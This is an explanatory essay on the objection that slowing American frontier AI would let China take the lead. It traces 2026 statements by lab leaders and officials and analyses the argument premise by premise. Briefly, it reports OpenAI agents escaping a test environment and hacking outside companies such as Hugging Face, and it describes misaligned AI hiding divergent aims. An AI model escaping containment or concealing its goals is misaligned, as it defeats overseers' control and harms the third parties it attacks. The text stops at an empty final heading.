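# The objection that slowing AI in the United States would hand China the lead

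## How the argument came to dominate the debate over slowing AI

Proposals to slow artificial intelligence (AI) development in the United States regularly meet the objection that if American developers hold back, China will build the technology anyway and take the lead. The world would then still face whatever dangers advanced AI brings, and the Chinese government would have the strongest systems. In July 2026, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" He was responding to more than a thousand employees of American AI companies who had just asked Washington to help create a way to slow AI down, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

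The objection predates 2026, but for years there was little need for it because the companies building the most capable systems showed little wish to slow down. Over the summer of 2026, their leaders came to support slowing down, at least publicly. When they took the idea to Washington, President Trump turned it down, citing China as the reason.

### The terms of the dispute

The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. The American companies at the frontier include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (including Google DeepMind) and Meta. Training and running their models takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity. The United States has tried to hold China back by limiting its access to compute through export controls, which are American and allied rules that restrict the sale of advanced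 chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run or modify them. No company or government can recall these models once they are released. Many of the strongest are Chinese. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that US labs and policymakers feared in July that such models were closing the gap with the American frontier.

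Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power as much as the Industrial Revolution did. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned that the change could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and come far faster, according to a summary of their statement by the law firm CMS (2026). A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the divergence may stay hidden until the system gets more autonomy or capability. Expecting transformative AI is a reason to want it in friendly hands first, while expecting misaligned AI is a reason to want nobody to build it in a hurry, and many people in this debate expect some of each.

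### Four degrees of restraint

"Slowing AI" can mean any of four measures, and the China objection is much stronger against some than against others.

The mildest measures require developers to test their models, publish their precautions or report accidents, but don't limit how fast they work. Several American states have such laws. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), sponsors of three of them called the recent misbehavior of AI systems a warning shot. A federal bill would go further by requiring frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate. The auditors could recommend changes but apparently not compel them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

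Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed while existing models stay in use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought even an extra year or two would be very valuable.

A pause is a complete but temporary stop to building more capable models. According to Semafor, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. A company can also pause on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach in July had forced his company to stop training models for a while.

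An indefinite ban has no end date. The best-known proposal for one is an open letter of October 2025, which called on the leading laboratories to stop pursuing superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that the halt would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely, along with strong public support. It would not cover all AI research. Legislators have also tried to suspend AI progress until federal oversight exists, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). That suspension would be a pause or a ban depending on how long Congress took.

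The differences between proposals matter because the objection is about lost time. An audit may delay a developer by a few weeks, while a ban that binds only Americans sets them back by all the progress their rivals make while it lasts. Yet people often answer one proposal with an objection to another. Three days after Amodei wrote that pacing would not halt progress, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that there could be no moratorium without losing the edge to China (Reuters, relayed in Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). European governments likewise responded that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

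### From the spring of 2026 to the July statement

Campaigners first called for a pause in a 2023 open letter. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, for a reason unrelated to China. He argues that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. By 2026 that reason no longer held. On April 7, according to Axios' chronology, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. On June 4 the company disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code. It warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and asked for the option to pause.

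*US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that at a congressional hearing on June 11, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead over China. The Trump administration was meanwhile holding back individual American models. Anthropic suspended two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another, GPT-5.6. The administration was therefore willing to make American companies wait for particular products, but it had not accepted that they should develop the next ones more slowly.

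On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had broken out of a closed test environment. They reached the open internet and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

One week later, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. After talking to many of them, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan, "They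 don't want a pause".

The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made that evening in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total soon reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Amodei signed, as did Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count of first-day signers as a share of staff numbers on LinkedIn: about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those shares are rough, and they show that most employees did not sign, but the seniority of those who did is more telling. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Elon Musk's company xAI was notably absent.

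The statement drew criticism from both sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording was far too soft for the danger. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the signers were insincere, because the companies were theirs and "they could just stop". The signers had already addressed this objection in the statement, writing that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back.

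That answer is the China objection applied to companies instead of countries. The signers used it to explain why no laboratory could stop alone, so they could hardly reject the same reasoning when a president used it to explain why no country could. They disagreed with the president about whether the problem had a solution.

### September 2026

The statement had some support in Congress, where Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed it on August 4 and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*. The government's own step that month was a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, whose terms were still unclear in mid-September, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

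A resignation then brought the matter to a much larger public. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He accused both of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). By then, Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not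 control the risks of its models.

Amodei published his essay four days later, on Saturday, September 12. The July signers had asked for the option to slow down later, but he now wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. His plan starts with outside evaluators working in each company and ends with democratic and authoritarian governments trying to coordinate. Altman and Musk publicly agreed within hours. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026).

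Anthropic tried to answer the China objection in advance. In one sentence, its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to require testing of frontier models in the United States, with the power to stop unsafe ones. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quoted her and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a bid to concentrate economic power in Anthropic.

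Asked the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he accepted the need for some guardrails but named none, and that he blamed unspecified "negative forces" for the warnings. Within days he called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. Chinese state media described the push as an American strategy to contain China.

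Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, disagreed with Trump and wanted action "so that we can slow down". But Congress remained divided and passed nothing, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. Experts also did not expect Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping to produce a slowdown, according to Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

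Policy institutes then took up the question. Brookings discussed it in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). On October 29, Parrack (2026) argued in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, that the United States probably can.

### Where the parties disagree

Amodei and Trump both want the United States to keep its lead, so much of their disagreement is about facts and forecasts, starting with the size of that lead. Parrack attributes the American advantage to having about nine times China's AI compute, rather than to being a few months ahead in research. People who watch Chinese open-weight models catch up think the lead is much smaller.

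The objection also depends on how much of China's progress comes from America's. Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, slower progress in the United States would slow them as well.

China's response is harder to predict. Catalini's question is based on the assumption that China would keep going. Coxon hopes that Chinese researchers, who are looking at the same problems, will reach the same conclusion he did.

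People also disagree about which outcome is worse. Amodei has warned for years about authoritarian governments controlling the most powerful AI, while Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, fears an international race that no nation wins. The United States may not have to choose between these risks. It could slow down on the condition that China does too, and speed up again if China does not, provided each government can find out what the other's laboratories are doing.

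## The premises of the argument

People usually make the China objection in a single sentence. In September 2026, for example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). It takes several more steps to get from there to a verdict on any particular proposal. For a given limit on American AI, the full argument runs as follows:

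1. The limit would slow American AI.
2. China would not slow in response.
3. China would therefore take the lead, or come close enough to matter.
4. A lead in AI brings lasting power over others.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that the limit reduces.
6. No available policy keeps both the limit and the lead.

Conclusion: the United States should not adopt the limit.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions in a related argument, the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who gains that control, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. These overlap with premises 2,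 4 and 5. But someone who objects to a particular limit must also show that the limit causes a delay, that the delay is long enough to change who leads, and that nothing else could make up for it.

Doubt about a premise weakens the objection but doesn't necessarily defeat it. Suppose someone gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are. The chance that the limit ends in lasting Chinese power is then about 41%, which is far too high for anyone who considers that outcome catastrophic.

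### From a limit to a Chinese lead

Premise 1, that the limit would slow American AI, is a claim about engineering and cost. It is false if compliance costs little or if the companies already do what the rule requires. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, noted that a rule the leading laboratories already follow doesn't slow them, though it doesn't make them much safer either. He also pointed out that some rules, especially restrictions on publishing research and models' trained parameters, would slow foreign developers more than American ones.

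*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, denies premise 1 for testing and disclosure laws like those of California and New York. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, have budgets of perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. Even if similar work cost OpenAI $25 million, that would be at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion the essay expected GPT-6's training to cost. People at AI companies thought delay and added complexity would bring the true cost closer to 1%. Outside audits and a system for tracking the location of chips might add another 1%. These are guesses, but the laws would still be cheap if the true figures were several times higher.

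Premise 2, that China would not slow in response, is a forecast about a foreign government and the companies under it. It could prove false if Beijing chose to slow down, either because it feared the same accidents or as part of a deal. *America First*, a Substack essay from the summer of 2026, suggested that Chinese developers who depend on distillation might also slow down without choosing to, but called this speculation.

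Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could start one. This is important evidence against the claim that the two countries are racing, but it weakens premise 2 less, because the premise holds even if China only continues at its present speed while the United States slows down. In their earlier paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum left open whether a country should race against an opponent who was certain to race regardless, but they argued that no opponent is certain to do so and that each side's behavior affects the other's.

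Premise 3, that China would take the lead or come close, depends on whether the limit delays American developers for longer than China would need to catch up. Estimates of the American lead range from Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which puts the gap between the best models at two to three months, to the Astral Codex Ten essay, which derives one to two years from America's larger stock of chips. Some of this disagreement comes from the word "lead", which can refer to three things:

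- A lead in models means having the most capable system.
- A lead in compute means having more capacity to build and run such systems.
- A lead in use means having put AI to work more widely in factories, offices and armed forces.

According to the essay, the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead in models. The essay predicts that China will be strongest in applying AI, since it already outperforms the United States in most advanced manufacturing. It describes China's strategy as accepting models a year or two behind American ones while building AI into robots, drones and missile targeting.

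A country can lose one kind of lead and keep the others. If American companies stopped training new models for a year but kept buying chips, their lead in models would shrink while their lead in compute might grow. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 mainly affects the use of AI. It requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination, which could discourage them from adopting it but does little to slow the laboratories. Someone who cites a Chinese model's score on a coding test as evidence of coming military defeat is assuming, without argument, that a lead in models brings a lead in use.

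The phrase "or come close enough to matter" is also a weak point. It makes premise 3 easier to accept, because China would not have to take the lead. But premise 4 then holds only if a rival that is merely close gains lasting power, which is much harder to show.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination, and he finds this part of the case "more asserted than demonstrated". The usual answer is that AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014 for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination".

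Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in the LessWrong post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, separated four claims that people tend to run together:

- It is possible to build AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to get that advantage first.
- The United States can get it in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
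- Trying to get it is America's best bet even after its rivals react.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other three. According to the post, people usually argue about the last one and assume the rest are true.

Premise 4 requires a version of the third claim that is specific to China, because it isn't enough that AI could in principle let somebody rule the world. The lead from this particular American limit would have to be large enough for China to build such a system before the Americans caught up again. China would then have to be able and willing to use it.

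Mateusz doubts that the United States could do the equivalent, because being much more powerful than an opponent is often not enough to control it. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted. In a more extreme case, the few dozen to few hundred inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal have stone-age technology, yet have driven off every attempt at contact. Mateusz concedes that nobody has had much to gain there.

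The examples are less reassuring when China is ahead. Mateusz asks whether a country could impose its will at an acceptable moral cost, and people who fear a Chinese lead worry that Beijing would accept costs that Washington would not. America's nuclear weapons are a better reason to doubt that China could impose its will. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defense good enough to stop every missile. But Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence.

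The size of the lead matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country with level-30 systems might dominate one with level-15 systems but not one with level-29 systems, and staying fifteen levels ahead may be very hard. A rival can steal the leading country's models, since AI companies in 2025 could not keep out a determined major state. It can also sabotage data centers or threaten to bomb them. These points apply equally whether China or the United States is ahead.

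Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension. If followers catch up easily, China could soon overtake a United States that slowed down, but the United States could then catch up just as easily. If catching up is hard, a Chinese lead might last, but China would have trouble gaining one. To hold both premises firmly, one must assume some threshold after which followers can no longer catch up with the leader.

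People who think a lead in AI would be decisive usually point to recursive self-improvement. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, argues that a race makes sense only in that case. Nobody became a world power by winning a race for electricity, automobiles or computers, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. The essay compares AI to the stealth bomber instead, because a country two years behind would still have AI that was only slightly worse. If AI starts to improve itself explosively, however, a six-month lead could become overwhelming overnight.

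The essay was written before GPT-5, and its author doubted that such an explosion would happen while computing power was the bottleneck. That doubt is harder to sustain now that Claude models write most of Anthropic's code. But if premise 4 is defended this way, a race matters most in the same scenario in which misaligned AI is most dangerous, because an AI that improves itself so quickly leaves its builders no time to find and fix its faults. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a government which loses control of its AI has no strategic advantage.

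A more modest version of premise 4 does not involve world domination. Lawfare quotes the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, as warning that a country that falls behind China on AI will "fall behind everywhere", including economically and militarily. Even *Most Technologies Aren't Races* accepts that an edge in AI might tip the outcome of a badly timed war. The economic claim is open to question, since Asia Society argues that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable commodities. Among users of the coding tool Cursor, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. The modest version is more plausible overall, but the harm it describes is smaller and easier to reverse, which makes the next premise harder to defend.

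### Weighing the outcomes and looking for alternatives

Premise 5, that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the limit reduces, is partly a moral judgment and partly a forecast of how each outcome would go. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, defended it in an essay against AI safety regulation by calling Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Rendall and colleagues reject it because misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction, which would leave no winner. Few people on either side of the China debate would go as far as *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, which doubts that it would matter much whether Xi Jinping or an American controlled an obedient superintelligence, since there would be more than enough wealth for everyone.

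The comparison in premise 5 is with only the part of the danger from AI that the limit removes. If a limit binds only American companies, a Chinese company could still build the system that people fear, so the limit adds less safety the stronger premise 2 is.

A single workable alternative would refute premise 6, that no available policy keeps both the limit and the lead. Amodei thinks pacing combined with a crackdown on chip sales and distillation would do so. The Astral Codex Ten essay on safety laws gives some support to the part about chips. It cites a calculation that letting China buy advanced American chips would cut America's compute advantage from between ten and thirty times to about two, a far bigger loss than any safety law then under discussion would cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would instead look to agreements with China, and perhaps to threats of sabotage against any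 country that races ahead.

Opponents can answer that such policies are possible in principle, but that Washington won't adopt them or Beijing won't agree. That is a fair reply from a member of Congress who must vote on a limit without those policies. It is harder for a president to use, because he largely decides whether the United States tightens chip controls or seeks an agreement.

### Four restraints tested against the six premises

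Four possible restraints would bind only American developers and leave existing models in use: a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and test results, a cap that halves the compute they may spend on developing new models, a 12-month pause, and an indefinite ban on building more capable models.

A rough calculation shows how much these policies differ in their effect on the lead. Suppose, as the Astral Codex Ten essay does, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years, and that this also holds for research compute, with every doubling worth the same amount of time. A law that raises training costs by 2% then sets American developers back by three to six days. Halving their research compute sets them back by about four to seven months, or 30% of the lead, but still leaves them with five times as much compute as China. A 12-month pause uses up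 between half of the lead and all of it. An indefinite ban uses up any lead if it lasts long enough.

| Premise | Disclosure law | Cap that halves research compute | 12-month pause | Indefinite ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It slows American AI | Hardly: by days | Yes: by some months | Yes: by about a year | Yes: for as long as it lasts |
| 2. China would not slow | Likely, but makes little difference | Likely, though China would have fewer new models to copy | Uncertain: China might match a pause or use it to catch up | Uncertain: China would have no newer American models to copy but a chance to lead |
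| 3. China takes the lead or comes close | No | Comes closer, but doesn't overtake while America has far more compute | Yes if the lead is a few months, doubtful if it is two years | Yes, if China keeps going |
| 4. The lead brings lasting power | Does not arise | Doubtful, since the gap would be small | Doubtful, unless AI begins to improve itself rapidly that year | More plausible, since the gap keeps growing |
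| 5. A Chinese lead is worse than the danger reduced | Does not arise | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed, with the most at stake on both sides |
| 6. No policy keeps both | No: the law leaves the lead intact | Doubtful: chip controls could make up for much of the loss | Doubtful: the pause could end early if China pressed on | Yes, unless China accepts the ban too |

The argument against a disclosure law fails at its first premise, whatever one believes about the Chinese government. For an indefinite American ban, premises 1, 3 and 6 are almost certain as long as China continues developing AI, and only someone who thinks the danger from AI is enormous could still support the ban. The argument's strength against the compute cap and the pause falls between these two cases and depends on other policies. For example, if the United States sold China enough chips to reduce the American advantage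 to a factor of two, the same cap would eliminate that advantage.

Premise 5 is the exception to this pattern because a stronger restraint can also prevent more harm, which strengthens the case for accepting it. A 12-month pause may put the lead at greater risk than a compute cap does, but it also gives researchers more time to make AI safe.

The objection applies best to the United States slowing down alone, which few people propose. Even Pause AI, which the Astral Codex Ten essay calls the most extreme organization of its kind, primarily wants an international pause under a treaty that China would sign. Some proposals for a compute cap also involve an agreement with China. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Continuations, suggested that the American and Chinese governments negotiate a limit on how many gigawatts of new data centers can be built.

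### From a total halt to any rule

Even if a total halt would lose the lead, it doesn't follow that any rule would, though people often reason as if it did. According to Lawfare, lobbyists and advertisers defended a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation by saying that America must not let China get ahead. But the moratorium targeted state AI rules in general, not just those that would slow frontier research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found the same fear among Republicans and Democrats and concluded that it had become a powerful argument against AI regulation. Altman was more careful at a Senate hearing in May 2025, when he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which allows for rules to which premise 1 doesn't apply.

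A better argument against small rules is that they add up. A lobbyist quoted in Lawfare complained of a "fractured, state-by-state system", and fifty different laws could well cost more than one. The Astral Codex Ten essay considers a case in which its estimate is ten times too low and there are ten such rules. Ten rules that each raised training costs by 10% would cut a tenfold advantage to about fourfold, which could decide a close race. Opponents may also expect legislators who pass a disclosure law to ask for a pause next. But these are predictions about future laws, and Congress could still pass a cheap rule now and reject an expensive one later.

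Another mistake is to treat a mutual limit as a unilateral one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the same blog, a supporter proposes a monitored slowdown that the Chinese government would join. The opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead during a unilateral pause. There are good reasons to doubt that China would agree to a mutual slowdown or keep its word, but the opponent never gives them.

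Supporters of restraint can make the opposite mistake of assuming that because disclosure laws have almost no downside, slowing down would have almost none either. The estimate of 1% or 2% applies to the laws under discussion in 2025. In September 2026, Amodei asked for slower improvement in the models themselves. Premise 1 is true of his proposal by design, so he has to dispute one of the later premises to answer the objection.

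## The case against slowing down

Amodei's critics in Washington answered him within days, mostly in remarks to reporters and posts on social media. They gave several reasons for refusing to slow down, only some of which concern China.

### What Trump, Sacks, Johnson and Bessent said

On September 8, before Amodei's essay appeared, Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*.

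In Ireland on September 13, Trump told reporters that guardrails were possible, but that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks, according to the Associated Press. By the next day he had written on Truth Social of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He named China as the main winner of a slowdown and warned Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose", his name for data centers, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Trump also said the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If the dangers won't happen, slowing down would be pointless even without China, so the China objection matters only to someone who thinks there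 is some danger to reduce.

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the AI leaders that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Johnson made a similar point on September 15, telling reporters that the companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and should do it if they want to. But he ruled out a moratorium, saying that losing the edge to China would affect the security of every American family, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). A week later Bessent told the business channel CNBC that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to" and that the government would not take over their legal liability.

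These invitations fit badly with the claim that slowing down would hand China the lead. If the American laboratories all slowed down by choice, China would gain as much time on them as if Congress had ordered it. Perhaps Sacks, Johnson and Bessent expect competition to keep the companies from slowing down, in which case inviting them to do so would not risk the lead. The companies had asked for help with this problem. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

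The administration was willing to cooperate with Beijing to some extent. On September 16, before trade talks with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). By October 3 the government planned to propose an emergency notification system for AI (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In November Bessent described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods of testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

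### How a few months could become a lasting gap

A more careful opponent of slowing down can accept that advanced AI is dangerous and that the United States is ahead, but argue that the lead may be too short to allow a slowdown. On the lowest estimates, the best American models are two or three months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If American laboratories ran at half speed for six months, they would lose three months of progress, and China could catch up without speeding up. Catalini asks why China would wait if the American laboratories paced themselves, and on these estimates that question is hard to answer.

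A country that falls slightly behind can try to catch up, but losing three months is less tolerable if AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. Suppose that China follows the same path as the United States six months later, that the first doubling of capability takes six months, and that each further doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. When the United States completes its first doubling, its systems are twice as capable as China's. Eighteen months later they are more than eight times as capable, although China is still only six months behind.

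If the United States instead pauses for a year at the start, the two countries change places and China gets the growing advantage. The example assumes that China could follow the path alone and at full speed, which is doubtful given its shortage of chips. Nobody can measure "capability" this neatly, either. But the example explains why someone might refuse to give up even a few months now that AI has begun to write most of a leading laboratory's code.

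Some of the best-known people who raise the objection can't use this argument because they don't believe its premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI is imminent a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. Sacks has said that winning means the world "runs on the American technology stack". That is a race for customers, in which a country that loses a few months can make up the lost ground.

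### A race without a finish line

In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch make a case against slowing down that doesn't depend on runaway growth. They were responding to calls like the 2023 open letter, whose signatories asked laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

They distinguish two kinds of race. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line, and only the final order matters. An indefinite race has no finish line, so the order matters at every moment, and the loser can always recover. Their example of an indefinite race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. After Britain unveiled HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, each country could answer the other's new battleships with more of its own, and neither gained an irreversible edge. Germany still feared being open to attack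 whenever its fleet was weaker.

Prasad and Welch think AI is a race of this kind. If so, the objection doesn't depend on its hardest premise to defend, that China would gain a permanent lead, because even a temporary lead would be dangerous. They worry most about Taiwan. If Chinese leaders saw that they had caught up with the United States but didn't expect to stay level, they might attack while they could. The historian Nick Mulder calls this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia".

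One of Mulder's own examples complicates the advice to pull further ahead. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected their dependence on America to keep growing. A Chinese government that watched the American lead widen every year might reason the same way. Prasad and Welch expect a larger lead to deter Xi Jinping, and it may, but it could also push him to act sooner.

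Their economic argument is about the longer term. If China developed transformative AI first, they write, the gap between the Chinese and American economies could grow exponentially, and large economies tend to win long wars. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Japan had better forces and in some cases better equipment, such as the Zero fighter. The Allies wore them down with a far larger industrial base, and American car factories helped make tanks and planes. Civilian AI could likewise be put to military use, improving research, logistics and manufacturing.

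This history is a stronger argument for leading in the use of AI than for leading in models, because the side with the more advanced weapons at the start lost to the side that could produce more. Countries in a race can also be wrong about which capability will decide a war. ChinaTalk's editor notes that the navies that raced to build battleships before 1914 had underinvested in submarines.

A short lead probably matters more in cyberattacks, because the model does the work itself and nobody has to build a factory first. If a government had a model as skilled at hacking as Claude Mythos three months before its rivals did, it could spend that time breaking into their systems before they knew which security flaws to repair. The advantage would shrink as others found and fixed the same flaws, but an intruder already inside a power grid or a military network may be hard to remove.

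Prasad and Welch conclude in their ChinaTalk essay that the United States should extend its lead unless "existential safety concerns" about AI become overwhelming. In 2023, few people in government or at the head of an AI company would have said that those concerns were overwhelming. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slowdown on safety grounds, and according to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. A reader could therefore accept the essay's whole argument and still favor slowing down now.

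### Restarting, and trusting China to stop

A restraint meant to be temporary could become permanent if nobody is able to end it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill that would freeze construction of any data center above 20 megawatts, with no end date. Politicians who later wanted to lift the freeze would face voters who like it. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of Americans opposed a new data center in their community.

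Construction is also slow to resume. Nathan Leamer, who directs the group Build American AI, wrote in *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that Chinese projects can go from planning to operation in months, while American ones take years. He reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects in two years, and argued that a moratorium would pause only American AI.

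But some restraints are easier to lift. Anthropic's suspension of two models under export controls lasted a few weeks. An executive order is easier to withdraw than an act of Congress, and a limit on training runs would let companies keep building data centers. The worry about restarting is therefore a good reason to oppose a freeze on construction, but a weaker reason to oppose pacing.

The United States could also make its restraint depend on a Chinese promise, but opponents doubt that China would keep it. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suggested that a slowdown might be harder to agree on than Cold War limits on nuclear weapons. One reason is that missile silos can be counted by satellite, while a forbidden training run could be hidden in a data center that also does ordinary work. Cheating could also matter more. A country gained little by secretly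 building a few extra missiles, but if each advance in AI speeds up the next, six months of undetected cheating might decide the contest.

Coxon, by contrast, thinks agreeing on a mutual slowdown "should be easy" once researchers in both countries see the danger. He gives little reason to expect the Chinese government to follow its researchers. Johnson said Trump and Xi would need to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another", but he rejected an international agency to regulate AI. The objection that China would cheat on a deal depends partly on whether inspectors could detect the cheating.

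### Leading as a form of safety

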